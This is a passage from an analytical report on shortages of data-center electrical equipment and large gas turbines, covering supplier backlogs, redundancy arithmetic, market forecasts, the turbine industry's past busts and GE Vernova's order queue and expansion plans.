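| Large diesel generators | No figure | 100–105 weeks, 2025–26 | 100–105 weeks | Linesight |

### Manufacturers' orders

The main suppliers of switchgear and UPS systems are Schneider Electric, Eaton, ABB, Siemens and Vertiv. Vertiv, which also makes cooling equipment, had a backlog of $9.5 billion at the end of September 2025. Vertiv (2026) reports that its fourth-quarter orders were 252 percent higher than a year earlier and more than twice those of the third quarter. Multiplying fourth-quarter sales of $2.9 billion by the company's ratio of orders to sales gives orders of about $8 billion. The backlog therefore probably ended the year near $15 billion, or about 15 months of sales at the fourth-quarter rate.

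Fifteen months is considerably longer than the 30 to 40 weeks that Linesight gives for a UPS. One likely reason is that customers have ordered equipment for buildings they will not finish until 2027. Dividing a backlog by annual sales can therefore overstate the wait, because the backlog includes orders that customers do not need yet.

Eaton (2026) reported that orders in its Electrical Americas division rose 41 percent over the 12 months to June 2026, and that companywide sales grew 14 percent in the second quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency effects. In November, the company raised its growth forecast for the year (dpa-AFX, *Eaton Raises FY26 Organic Growth Outlook*, 2026). Equipment World reports that the generator maker Cummins had a record first quarter in its power division, which Cummins credited to demand for data-center backup power.

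Many suppliers told Linesight in the second quarter of 2026 that they had some spare capacity, although a growing share were running close to full. Linesight elsewhere calls the electrical equipment market "fully constrained", a stronger claim than its survey supports.

### How redundancy multiplies the order

Data centers buy more equipment than their load requires, so that a failure or a repair doesn't stop the computers. Engineers use N for the number of units needed to carry the load. An N+1 design adds a spare to each group of units. A 2N design has two sets, each able to carry the whole load.

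A 100 MW data center divided into 2.5 MW blocks, each with its own generator, transformer, switchboard and UPS, needs 40 blocks if it has no redundancy. One spare block could make the site N+1, but only with switchgear that could connect it in place of any of the 40. Designers therefore usually divide the blocks into smaller groups, each with its own spare. One spare for every four blocks brings the total to 50, while a 2N design needs 80.

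To see what the extra equipment buys, suppose each block is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A group of four with no spare then falls short whenever any block is out:

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 percent of the time

With a fifth block, the group falls short only when at least two of the five are out:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.10 percent

If each of the four blocks has its own duplicate, some load loses power only when both members of a pair are out:

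1 − (1 − 0.01²)⁴ = 0.04 percent

| Design | Blocks | Total rating | Time a group falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 40 | 100 MW | 3.9% |
| N+1, groups of four plus a spare | 50 | 125 MW | 0.10% |
| 2N | 80 | 200 MW | 0.04% |

Going from N to N+1 takes 25 percent more equipment and cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 40. Going from N+1 to 2N takes 60 percent more equipment and cuts the shortfall by a further factor of about 2.5. Real failures are not independent, because a fire or an operator's mistake can disable several blocks at once. Physically separate sets protect better against such failures. Still, a developer who accepts N+1 for the generators can order 50 large engines instead of the 80 that a 2N design needs. Some new designs omit generators or the central UPS.

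### Wood Mackenzie's forecast for 2030

In April 2026, Wood Mackenzie forecast that the US market for data-center electrical equipment would grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the forecast assumes that US data-center capacity will rise from about 24 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030. It also assumes that hyperscalers' annual demand will rise between 2025 and 2030 from 1,573 to 9,395 units for pad-mount transformers, from 786 to 4,698 for medium-voltage switchgear, and from 1,966 to 11,745 for power distribution units.

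All of these counts grow by the same factor, 5.97. Wood Mackenzie seems to have multiplied a fixed list of equipment per megawatt by a single forecast of new capacity. The transformer and switchgear figures are therefore not separate evidence of a boom, and an error in the capacity forecast affects all of them. A fixed list also leaves out design changes, such as less redundancy or larger units.

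The quantities are at least plausible. I estimated earlier that an AI campus needs 560 distribution transformers per gigawatt, so 9,395 units a year would serve about 17 GW of new hyperscale capacity. That is less than the average of 21.5 GW a year that all data centers would add by growing from 24 to 110 GW over four years.

The starting value is less certain. Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026), a corrected article on the same forecast, puts 2025 spending at $2.6 billion. A rise from there to $65 billion would be 25-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a sixfold rise in equipment unless prices quadruple. The $20 billion figure fits the equipment counts better if it refers to 2026.

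Forecasters also disagree about how much capacity already exists. S&P Global (2026) cites an estimate by its 451 Research unit that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to US data centers in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines, and will supply 183.2 GW by 2030. The 2025 figure is more than twice Wood Mackenzie's for 2026, and the forecast increase is 119 GW, compared with Wood Mackenzie's 86 GW. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap, but equipment demand depends on the increase, and the two forecasts of it differ by more than a third.

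In Wood Mackenzie's *The US data centre electrical equipment market*, McNutt, Boucher and Dudley acknowledge that data-center demand is harder to predict than other loads and that developers will not build every planned project. Developers are still looking for power for about 600 GW of the projects the consultancy tracks, compared with 183 GW for which they have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities.

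The forecast also contains a rough estimate of how much the bottlenecks limit growth. In a slower scenario, equipment waits stay at 18 to 36 months, manufacturers struggle to expand, and long queues for grid connections persist. Capacity still reaches about 95 GW in 2030. If the 110 GW figure represents the faster scenario, in which the industry overcomes these problems, the bottlenecks reduce additions over four years from 86 GW to 71 GW, or by about 17 percent. Equipment accounts for only part of that reduction.

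### Which items set the schedule

Suppose a building takes 24 months and needs its electrical equipment by month 16, which leaves eight months for installation and testing. A developer can order switchgear in month 7 if it takes 40 weeks to arrive, but must order it about three months before construction starts if it takes 84 weeks. A generator that takes 104 weeks must be ordered eight months before construction starts, and high-voltage breakers 8 to 20 months before.

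Switchgear and UPS systems should therefore rarely delay a developer who orders on time, but generators can. Linesight calls them the defining factor in many delivery schedules. The engine maker Baudouin says late generators postpone the tests that check whether all of a building's systems work together. An operator can rent temporary generators or open with less backup, at some cost and risk.

A project waiting several years for a new grid connection has time to receive all this equipment first. Amazon's North Carolina application fits this pattern, since it includes 57 temporary generators to supply power until the grid connections are complete. Where the grid already has capacity, or the developer builds a plant on site, the delivery of generators and high-voltage breakers is more likely to determine the opening date.

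Industry surveys differ on whether equipment or power is the bigger obstacle to building data centers. In 2024 and 2025, over 40 percent of the operators Uptime Institute asked about project delays blamed manufacturing and equipment, while 21 to 25 percent blamed power availability. In Foley & Lardner's *Foley Report Reveals Growth in Data Center Industry Faces New Strategic Challenges*, 54 percent of respondents named energy availability and redundancy as the greatest obstacle to development through 2030. The Uptime respondents were mostly running existing sites, and Donnellan and colleagues note that most such operators have enough power for their near-term plans. The Foley result probably better describes developers of new gigawatt campuses, who usually still have to find power.

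### Bulk buying and prefabricated modules

Large buyers can shorten their own waits by ordering the same design many times. The manufacturer completes the engineering and approvals once, and the buyer can send each finished unit to whichever site is ready. According to McKinsey, hyperscalers also reserve factory slots early and pay premiums for certainty about delivery. These practices help the buyer, but they don't raise the factory's output unless the repeated design also lets it work faster.

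Prefabricated power modules take standardization further. A factory mounts a UPS, switchgear and often a transformer on a steel frame or in an enclosure, wires them together and tests them as a unit. Workers at the site only have to set the module in place and connect it, which reduces the skilled labor needed there. The method also saves time because the factory can assemble modules while the building is still going up.

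Prefabrication does not remove the wait for components. A module can't leave the factory until its last breaker or UPS arrives, and the factory also needs skilled workers. Linesight finds that shortages of several components at once still limit the supply of prefabricated electrical systems, and that prices for these systems have risen faster than prices for stand-alone UPS units. The evidence that modules shorten construction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shorten equipment lead times.

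Buyers who order early can still face price increases. Boucher says that manufacturers have gone back to customers a year after they placed their orders and demanded 20 percent more to keep to the delivery schedule, and that hyperscalers pay.

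## The collapse in turbine orders of 2017–2020 and the makers' caution since

Gas turbine makers entered the AI boom with little spare capacity because they had spent much of the previous decade shrinking. Three companies make most of the world's large turbines: Siemens Energy in Germany, Mitsubishi Power in Japan, and GE Vernova, which General Electric (GE) spun off in 2024. Their market has slumped twice since 2000.

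### The US boom and bust around 2000

In the 1990s, US regulators opened electricity generation to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants that would sell power at market prices. World turbine orders rose sharply from 1998 and reportedly peaked at 108 GW in 2000 (POWER, 2025). Makers charged reservation fees, as they do again today, and buyers who couldn't wait tried to buy production slots from one another.

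Developers built too many plants, power prices fell, and several developers ran out of money. GE, the largest turbine maker, underestimated the downturn at first. Its chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts in December 2001 that orders could fall a "little" the following year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). Seven months later, GE (2002) forecast that US turbine orders and shipments would drop by at least 80 percent within two years, and announced about 2,500 job cuts.

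GE's results still looked excellent because its factories were working through old orders. GE (2003) reported that it shipped 323 heavy-duty turbines in 2002 and that its power division earned $6.3 billion on sales of $22.9 billion. It shipped only 53 of those turbines in the fourth quarter, after averaging 90 a quarter in the first three. Modern Power Systems' *GE shows the H turbine to the world* reported that the division's head, John Rice, then expected new orders of no more than 50 GW a year in 2003 and 2004, half the 2002 figure. High profits and a long backlog are therefore poor evidence that a turbine boom will last.

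### The decline of the 2010s

The second downturn was more gradual. Turbomachinery International's *Gas turbine sales remain flat* (2021) reports that annual world orders fell from about 50 GW to just under 40 GW in the five years to 2020. The lowest point was probably 2018, when GE warned that orders could be as low as 30 GW, according to the same publication's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*. Turbines were also getting bigger, so factories had fewer to build for each gigawatt ordered. Between 2012 and 2020, orders fell 42 percent in megawatts and 67 percent in units.

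GE's *2018 Annual Report* attributes the weak turbine market to overcapacity, renewable energy and more efficient use of electricity. Siemens (2017) expected demand to settle at about 110 large turbines a year, while the world's factories could make about 400. Turbine prices fell 30 percent between 2014 and 2017, according to Zee Business's *Siemens to cut 6,900 jobs to tackle flailing turbines business*.

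GE put annual demand for heavy-duty turbines at 25 to 30 GW. If Siemens's figure of 110 turbines describes the same market, the turbines average about 230 to 270 MW each, and factories able to make 400 a year could produce 90 to 110 GW. That capacity estimate is probably high, because Siemens was defending job cuts at the time and counted what factories could technically build, whether or not they had the staff.

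By late 2025, the surplus had become a shortage. Wood Mackenzie estimated world capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year and orders at 110 GW, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. S&P Global's *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) puts 2025 orders at more than 100 GW, second only to the peak of the early 2000s. If the capacity estimates for 2017 and 2025 are both right, the industry lost between a quarter and almost half of its capacity over that period.

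| Year | World orders | World factory capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 108 GW | No figure | POWER |
| 2003 | 50 GW at most (forecast) | No figure | Modern Power Systems |
| 2017 | About 35 GW, implied | 90–110 GW, implied | Turbomachinery International; Siemens |
| 2020 | Just under 40 GW | No figure | Turbomachinery International |
| 2025 | 100–110 GW | 60–70 GW | Luckow; Energy Central |

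### How the three makers responded

In November 2015, GE completed its $10.1 billion purchase of the power and grid businesses of Alstom, a French rival, according to POWER. Demand for new power plants was already slowing, as *GE to cut 12,000 jobs in power business* notes. GE's sales of heavy-duty turbines fell from 102 in 2017 to 42 in 2018. Its power division went from a $4.2 billion profit in 2016 to a $0.8 billion loss in 2018.

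In December 2017, GE (2017) announced plans to cut about 12,000 jobs in its power division, nearly 18 percent of the division's workforce. GE said it had misjudged the market, according to The Wall Street Journal (2017).

In October 2018, GE said it expected to write off about $23 billion of goodwill, the asset a buyer records when it pays more for a business than the value of its identifiable assets minus its liabilities. On an earnings call later that month, GE (2018) put the charge at $22 billion and attributed most of it to Alstom. The charge could exceed the price of the whole acquisition because the large liabilities of Alstom's business increased the goodwill GE recorded.

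The writedown cost GE no cash, so the fall in annual profit is a better measure of the damage. The weak market caused only part of that fall. In the second half of 2018, the division recorded $1.4 billion of charges for defective turbine blades, troubled projects and less profitable service contracts. Without those charges, the division would have made a small profit.

GE then planned for a permanently smaller market. Its new chief executive, Larry Culp, told investors in January 2019 that the company had to resize its costs, capital spending and supply chains for a market of 25 to 30 GW a year. In 2025, US buyers alone ordered 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines, according to Luckow.

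GE's factory in Greenville, South Carolina, shipped 244 heavy-duty turbines in 2002. By early 2025 it could make 55 a year, according to Turbomachinery International (2025). Today's turbines are much larger, but if those shipped in 2002 averaged 130 MW, they totaled about 32 GW. That is more than the 20 GW a year that GE Vernova first set as its expansion target for all its gas turbine factories.

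Siemens felt the downturn later than GE because an €8 billion order from Egypt, the largest in its history, kept its German factories busy for two years. In November 2017 it announced 6,900 job cuts, about 6,100 of them in its power and gas division, and planned to close sites in Görlitz and Leipzig. In 2019 it announced 2,700 more job cuts in power generation, according to Gulf Times. Siemens spun off the business as Siemens Energy in September 2020, so the turbine maker could rely less on profits from Siemens's other divisions.

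Mitsubishi merged its power-plant business with Hitachi's in 2014 and bought out Hitachi's share in 2020. It came through the downturn in a strong position, and in 2022 and 2023 it sold more of the most advanced large turbines than either rival. But it remained cautious about expanding. The student blogger abhayterminal writes in *Gas Turbines* that management favored a "lean approach" because it was unclear whether high demand would last.

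### What a new production line would earn

Capacity discipline means building no more factory capacity than a maker expects to need in the long run, even if it could sell more turbines now. A new production line costs money immediately and pays off only if orders last. Limiting capacity also keeps turbines scarce, which raises the price of each one the maker sells.

A hypothetical maker that can build 20 GW of turbines a year could add 4 GW of annual capacity for $1 billion. That cost is similar to a Siemens Energy plan that, according to abhayterminal, would raise the company's large-turbine capacity by about 20 percent for $1 billion, although some of that money goes to grid equipment. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027. If a quarter of that price is profit, the extra 4 GW would earn the maker $600 million a year.

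The new line opens at the start of 2028. It runs for ten years if orders last, but if they collapse after 2030, it runs for three years and the maker then spends $500 million to close it. The extra supply might also lower prices by $20 per kilowatt, or about 3 percent, on all 24 GW that the maker sells each year, which would cost the maker $480 million a year.

| Billions of dollars | Orders last through 2037 | Bust after 2030 |
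|---|---|---|
| Building the line | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Profit on the extra turbines | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Closing the line | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Result if prices hold** | **+5.0** | **+0.3** |
| Lower prices on all sales | −4.8 | −1.4 |
| **Result if prices fall** | **+0.2** | **−1.1** |

If prices hold, the line makes money even with a bust. If the extra supply lowers prices, expansion pays only when the chance of a bust is below about 15 percent. In this example, fear of a bust alone does not explain the makers' restraint at today's prices, but concern about pushing prices down could.

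The calculation was different before the boom. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that prices will rise 195 percent from their 2019 level, which implies a 2019 price of about $200 per kilowatt. With the same profit margin and no price effect, the line would have gained $1.0 billion if orders lasted and lost $0.9 billion in a bust. A maker that had just been through a bust had good reason not to take that risk.

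The example leaves out maintenance. Makers earn money from servicing a turbine for decades, which gives them more reason to expand. GE Vernova entered 2026 with a backlog of about $85 billion in services and $65 billion in equipment, according to its *BofA Global Industrials Conference 2026* (2026). The example also assumes that rivals don't expand. If they do, prices fall whether or not this maker builds its line, so it has less to gain by waiting.

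### What executives have said since 2024

In October 2024, Takao Tsukui of Mitsubishi Power forecast world gas turbine orders of 60 GW a year from 2024 through 2026, up from an average of 40 GW a year in the previous three years. He said data centers were growing much faster than his company had expected, according to Energy Connects' *World's Top Gas Turbine Maker Sees AI Boom Lifting Orders*.

GE Vernova had decided that summer to expand to about 20 GW a year. In early 2025, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he did not foresee going beyond that (quoted in Nieboer, *Gas Turbines Are Getting Hard to Find*). Customers had reserved 9 GW of production slots in November 2024 alone. GE Vernova raised prices in December and again around February, which Strazik said was because fewer slots were left. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, planned to expand capacity by about 30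 percent.

GE Vernova moved past its limit within a year. Its *2025 Investor Update* (December 2025) describes plans to make another 4 GW of turbines a year at its two existing gas turbine factories. Half would come from Belfort, France, which could make more of an older 90 MW model without capital spending. The company would lose little on this kind of expansion if orders fell, because it could stop making the extra turbines without abandoning a new factory.

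By September 2026, Strazik was emphasizing speed, telling a Morgan Stanley conference that GE Vernova was accelerating its additions to gas turbine capacity by 50 percent that year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* reports that the company has also described its gas turbine orders as strong but slower. Makers that start expanding late in a boom risk opening new capacity after demand has peaked, which is how the maker in the example above loses money.

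### Past losses or pricing power

Makers say they are being prudent, and good evidence supports them. Few people in the industry expected the boom. A forecast in Turbomachinery International's *Gas Turbine Market Report* was for orders to grow by 7 to 10 percent in 2025, from almost 60 GW in 2024, but they grew by about two-thirds or more. In the podcast episode *The gas turbine crunch*, the consultant Anthony Brough says that earlier busts have left the industry nervous and that it views the new peak with "guarded optimism".

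Long-run forecasts also support caution, because even the current expansion plans could leave the industry with surplus capacity in the 2030s. Luckow expects those plans to raise makers' annual capacity by roughly 30 percent by 2030, which would bring Wood Mackenzie's figure of 60 to 70 GW up to 78 to 91 GW. Luckow also expects worldwide additions of gas-fired power to peak at 96 GW in 2030, then settle at around 60 GW a year. Some of those additions will be steam turbines in combined-cycle plants, so the need for gas turbines will be lower still.

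The case for pricing power starts with market concentration. The three makers control more than 70 percent of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, and 87 percent of orders, according to abhayterminal. Strazik has said that GE Vernova has about half the market. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so GE Vernova alone would contribute about 2,500 points, more than the 1,800 above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

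Scarcity has also been very profitable. GE Vernova added $8 billion of expected profit margin to its equipment backlog in 2025. Strazik's comments in early 2025 show that he understood the link between the capacity limit and prices, but not that he set the limit to raise prices.

Market concentration alone cannot explain the high prices. The same three companies dominated the market when prices fell 30 percent between 2014 and 2017. They have also competed for share since, and GE Vernova retook the lead in advanced turbines from Mitsubishi in 2024. No public evidence points to an agreement to limit output. Wood Mackenzie also reports shortages of skilled workers and components, which have limited how fast makers could expand.

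Prudence explains the lack of spare capacity at the start of the boom better than pricing power does. Makers shrank their factories when turbines were cheap and plentiful, so they had no scarcity to exploit. Pricing power probably explains more of their restraint since 2025, because prices are now high enough for a new line to pay for itself quickly and customers take on some of the risk by paying reservation fees.

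New competitors have less reason than the three leading makers to limit output. The Italian maker Ansaldo Energia, which acquired some of Alstom's turbine technology when European regulators required GE to sell it, is returning to the US market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). If extra output pushed prices down, a leader might lose more on its other sales than it earned from the added ones. Ansaldo has few US sales, so it can gain from output that would lose a leader money.

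## What gas turbine makers' order books show about supply to 2031

Customers have already claimed most of the large gas turbines that the leading makers expect to build by the end of 2030. GE Vernova (2026) reported in July that it had 116 GW under contract, nearly six years of output at the 20 GW annual rate it was about to reach. Of that total, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations.

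The queue has grown since. GE Vernova signed 52 GW of turbine contracts in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the company's October results. The company now expects to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract, up from its July forecast of 125 GW.

### How the queue grew

Signings add to the queue, shipments reduce it, and conversions of reservations into firm orders leave the total unchanged. The second quarter of 2025 is a simple example. Industrial Info Resources reports that GE Vernova signed 2 GW of firm orders and 7 GW of reservations, converted 3 GW of older reservations, and shipped 5 GW:

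Firm orders: 29 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 29 GW

Reservations: 21 + 7 − 3 = 25 GW

Firm orders can therefore rise without new demand. They rose by 9 GW in the second quarter of 2026, but Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports 10 GW of conversions that quarter.

Most of the growth came after September 2025. The total rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of that year (GE Vernova, 2025) and by another 21 GW in the fourth (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

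| End of quarter | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Q2 2025 | 29 | 25 | 55 |
| Q3 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| Q4 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| Q1 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Q2 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| Q3 2026 (estimate) | | | 122 |
| Q4 2026 (company forecast) | | | At least 130 |

The third-quarter 2026 estimate comes from subtraction. GE Vernova signed 21 GW in the first quarter, according to AlphaStreet's *GE Vernova Inc GEV Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and 20 GW in the second, which leaves about 11 GW for the third. If it shipped 5 GW as planned, the total rose to about 122 GW.

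Signings thus fell by almost half in one quarter. Demand may not be weakening, because GE Vernova had said it would spend the second half of the year converting reservations, and new customers now have to commit to deliveries about five years away. But the company's forecast of further growth does not rule out a large fall in orders. When an analyst asked in July whether 2026 would be the peak year for orders, chief executive Scott Strazik answered that the total under contract would keep growing in 2027. With shipments of 20 GW a year, signings of 25 GW would be enough for that. Reaching 130 GW this year takes more than 60 GW of signings, so orders could fall by more than half in 2027 and the total would still grow.

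### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

On firm orders alone, Siemens Energy was ahead of GE Vernova in mid-2026, by 69 GW to 53 GW. News reports often compare GE Vernova's 116 GW, which includes reservations, with smaller figures for its rivals. Jaffe (2026) gives 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines, both from August. Siemens Energy's figure seems to cover firm orders only. S&P Global reports that the company had an order backlog of about 60 GW at the end of March and forecast 90 to 100 GW, including reservations, by the end of September.

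Siemens Energy's backlog rose from about 60 to 69 GW in a quarter when it booked 15 GW, so it delivered about 6 GW, a rate of roughly 24 GW a year. At that rate the 60 GW would last until about the end of September 2028. This fits the company's statement that it was booked out until its 2028 fiscal year, which ends that month. A queue of 90 to 100 GW would last until the second half of 2030. These estimates rest on a single quarter, and faster production would shorten the wait.

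If all of Mitsubishi's 35 GW is also firm, the three companies together had about 157 GW of firm orders in mid-2026. That is more than two years of worldwide output, which Wood Mackenzie estimates at 60 to 70 GW a year.

A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that supply, not demand, was limiting the market. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports a record quarter at Baker Hughes, which makes smaller turbines, so the shortage extends beyond the largest machines.

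### When GE Vernova's queue clears

GE Vernova has published enough of its production plan to estimate when it could deliver everything under contract. It planned to build 5 GW a quarter from July 2026 through 2027, up from about 3 GW before. It targets 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It has given no figure for 2029, but the midpoint of those two targets is 27 GW.

From July 2026 to the end of 2030, that plan produces:

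10 + 20 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 111 GW

If output instead grows gradually to 22 GW in 2027, the sum is 113 GW. In both cases, GE Vernova would take until early 2031 to ship the 116 GW it had under contract in July. If the amount under contract reaches the forecast 130 GW at the end of 2026, shipping it all would take until December 2031, because GE Vernova would ship 101 GW from 2027 through 2030 and need most of 2031 for the other 29 GW.

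| Case | Queue (GW) | Queue clears |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 116 | February 2031 |
| End of September 2026 (estimate) | 122 | July 2031 |
| End of December 2026 (company forecast) | 130 | December 2031 |
| Forecast, but expansion is a year late | 130 | April 2032 |
| Forecast, but output stays at 20 GW a year | 130 | Mid-2033 |
| Forecast, but a fifth of reservations lapse | 117 | July 2031 |
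| Forecast, but half of reservations lapse | 98 | November 2030 |

The last two cases assume that reservations make up half of the 130 GW. GE Vernova expects firm orders to overtake reservations by the end of the year, so the true share should be a little lower.

Cancellations would give new buyers only limited help. Even if customers canceled half their reservations, the remaining contracts would fill the factories until late 2030. A buyer who could use a canceled slot in 2028 would benefit a great deal, but GE Vernova could offer those slots first to customers already in the queue.

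The expansion matters more, because without it the same queue would last a year and a half longer. The plan also depends on suppliers, and if it ran a year late, the queue would end in spring 2032.

### What "sold out" means

Makers and journalists give dates from 2028 to 2031 for when turbines are sold out. Most of these dates can be right because some count only firm orders and others include reservations. GE Vernova's 53 GW of firm orders would fill its factories until December 2028, and adding its reservations extends that to early 2031. Siemens Energy's date of fiscal 2028 matches its firm orders, and the company said in the same interview that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

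A manufacturer described as "sold out" also usually still has some slots. GE Vernova said in July that by the end of 2026 it would be "mostly sold out" through 2030 and have sold more than half of its 2031 slots. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that the company was already taking reservations for 2031. A buyer who needs one small turbine may find an opening that wouldn't help a utility planning a large plant.

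Expanding production also creates new delivery slots. If GE Vernova had stayed at 24 GW a year after 2028, it would have built 48 GW in 2029 and 2030 combined. The new target raises that to about 57 GW, so in July the company had roughly 9 GW more to sell for years that buyers might have thought were sold out.

These are the dates when turbines ship from the factory, and the power plants start up later. A developer offered a turbine for 2030 might not get power from it until 2032.

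### Blades, forgings and skilled workers

GE Vernova is expanding inside its existing factories. By July it had installed 325 new machines for gas turbine production and expected to reach about 400 by year-end. Further machines will support the increase to 30 GW. Customers' down payments are funding the expansion, so money is not the main obstacle.

Parts take longer. The hottest section of a turbine contains rotating blades and fixed vanes, which direct the gas onto the blades. To cast a blade or vane, a foundry molds a wax copy around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages. It coats the wax with layers of ceramic, melts the wax out and pours molten nickel alloy into the hollow shell. For a single-crystal part, the foundry then slowly draws the mold out of the furnace so the metal solidifies from one end into one continuous crystal. Workers dissolve the core, inspect the part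 and scrap it if they find a serious flaw.

Parts for a large power turbine are much bigger than those for a jet engine, so they cool more slowly and are harder to cast without defects. To produce more, a foundry needs furnaces and engineers who can work out why parts fail inspection. Customers also have to approve any new process before the foundry can sell parts made with it.

Aircraft engines need similar blades and vanes. Two of the main foundry companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, supply both industries. Engine makers also have long order books and replace many blades during maintenance. Competition for these parts is most direct for aeroderivative turbines, which share much of their design with aircraft engines.

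Large forgings also limit turbine supply. The blades sit on heavy metal disks that spin at 3,000 or 3,600 revolutions a minute, depending on the grid frequency. A forge heats a large ingot and squeezes it under a press to strengthen the metal. The forged disk then goes through heat treatment, machining and an ultrasonic inspection for hidden cracks, which could make it burst at full speed. Few presses can handle the biggest pieces, and makers of generators, steam turbines and nuclear reactors also need those presses.

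GE Vernova has to arrange these parts years ahead. Strazik said in July 2026 that he could see the castings and forgings arriving in 2027 for 2028's higher output. The company had also made progress over the previous 90 days on securing parts for its 2030 target of 30 GW. A decision today to raise output would probably add few large turbines before 2029.

Training workers also takes time. Finance chief Ken Parks said GE Vernova began hiring for its Greenville factory about a year before the increase to 20 GW and had the new workers train beside experienced staff. The new workers produced little at first, an expense a maker accepts only if it expects orders to last. In July 2026 the company also bought Robotech Automation, a small engineering firm, to speed up its use of robots.

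### Turbines already in service

Makers also need castings to keep existing turbines running. GE Vernova's largest and most efficient model, the HA, needs a major maintenance stop every four years if it runs continuously. The company has 130 HA turbines in operation and 325 commissioned or under contract. Once all 325 are running, there will be about 81 major stops a year, up from about 33 today.

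Strazik expects this work to need some of the new capacity by the mid-2030s. It will take little capacity from new turbines before 2031, because most of those HAs are not yet operating. It still makes expansion less risky for GE Vernova, because the company can use some of the same machines to make replacement parts if orders for new turbines fall after 2030.

### Expansion across the industry

GE Vernova's targets are large compared with forecasts for the whole industry. Meeting them would raise its annual output by 15 GW by 2030 if the starting point is the 15 GW that Parks cited, or by 18 GW if it is recent shipments of about 3 GW a quarter. S&P Global's Luckow expected all makers together to add roughly 30 percent, which is 18 to 21 GW on Wood Mackenzie's base.

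Siemens Energy plans to expand by about 30 percent, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Power's parent, announced in 2025 that it aimed to double its turbine output within two years. If all three succeed, world capacity will probably grow by more than Luckow forecast. But the three rely on many of the same foundries and forges, so they may not all be able to expand on schedule.

Strazik's September remark about accelerating capacity additions by 50 percent probably refers to the plan he announced in July to raise annual capacity from 20 GW to 30 GW. On the July call, Goldman Sachs analyst Joe Ritchie recalled that GE Vernova had said it might expand again when the total under contract exceeded five times its annual capacity. With 116 GW under contract and annual capacity of 20 GW, the ratio was 5.8. With 130 GW under contract and annual capacity of 30 GW, it will be 4.3, and the total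 would have to pass 150 GW for the ratio to exceed five again.

Makers are also trying to control more of their parts supply. GE Vernova bought the gas turbine parts business of Woodward, a US supplier, in early 2025, according to AllMind's *GEV Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The purchase lets GE Vernova decide which orders that business fills first, but it doesn't add production by itself. Howmet has been adding casting capacity for aircraft engines and power turbines, which should increase total supply more.

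The most important new competitor in the United States may be Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company that makes large gas turbines and has its own foundry and heavy forging press. ServerNews reports that Doosan has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders. Although this count does not reflect turbine size or deliveries, it suggests that US buyers will accept a supplier with a short track record when the established makers offer delivery dates in the 2030s. Doosan and Italy's Ansaldo Energia could ease the shortage for individual projects by 2030, but neither is likely to match GE Vernova's planned increase.

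Smaller machines could add more supply than new manufacturers of large machines. Strazik said GE Vernova can see clearly how much heavy-duty capacity there will be over the next six years and considers it balanced with demand, but is less sure how much small equipment will reach the market.

### Prices

Turbine prices are still rising. GE Vernova's price per kilowatt on equipment orders was more than 20 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. ServerNews reports that the company expects the average for all of 2026 to be nearly 50 percent above the 2025 average. The two figures are consistent if prices at the end of 2025 were already about 25 percent above that year's average.

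Part of this increase comes from a change in what customers bought. GE Vernova said that second-quarter orders included more of the equipment that combined-cycle plants need besides gas turbines, and more aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt than heavy-duty machines. The price of an identical turbine has therefore risen by less than 50 percent, but the company has not published a like-for-like figure.

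Wood Mackenzie forecasts a turbine price of $600 per kilowatt in 2027, about three times the 2019 price implied by its figures. Whole plants have also become far more expensive. In March 2025, John Ketchum, chief executive of the US power company NextEra Energy, said that a combined-cycle plant like one it had built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. NextEra is a large developer of wind and solar power, so it benefits when gas looks expensive, but it also builds gas plants and knows their costs.

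By these figures, the turbine accounts for about a quarter of a plant's price and no more than about a quarter of the increase, since turbine prices rose by around $400 per kilowatt and plant prices by more than $1,600. The rest of the increase must come from other equipment, construction labor and contractors' margins, so more turbine factories alone would not make gas plants cheap again.

### From reservation to working plant

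Customers seem to have kept their reservations so far. GE Vernova's total was 83 GW at the end of 2025, and the company signed another 41 GW in the first half of 2026. Without shipments or cancellations, the total would have risen to 124 GW, but it rose to 116 GW. Shipments of about 3 GW a quarter account for about 6 GW of the difference, and rounding could account for the other 2 GW. Cancellations were therefore probably small compared with the 43 GW of reservations at the start of the year.

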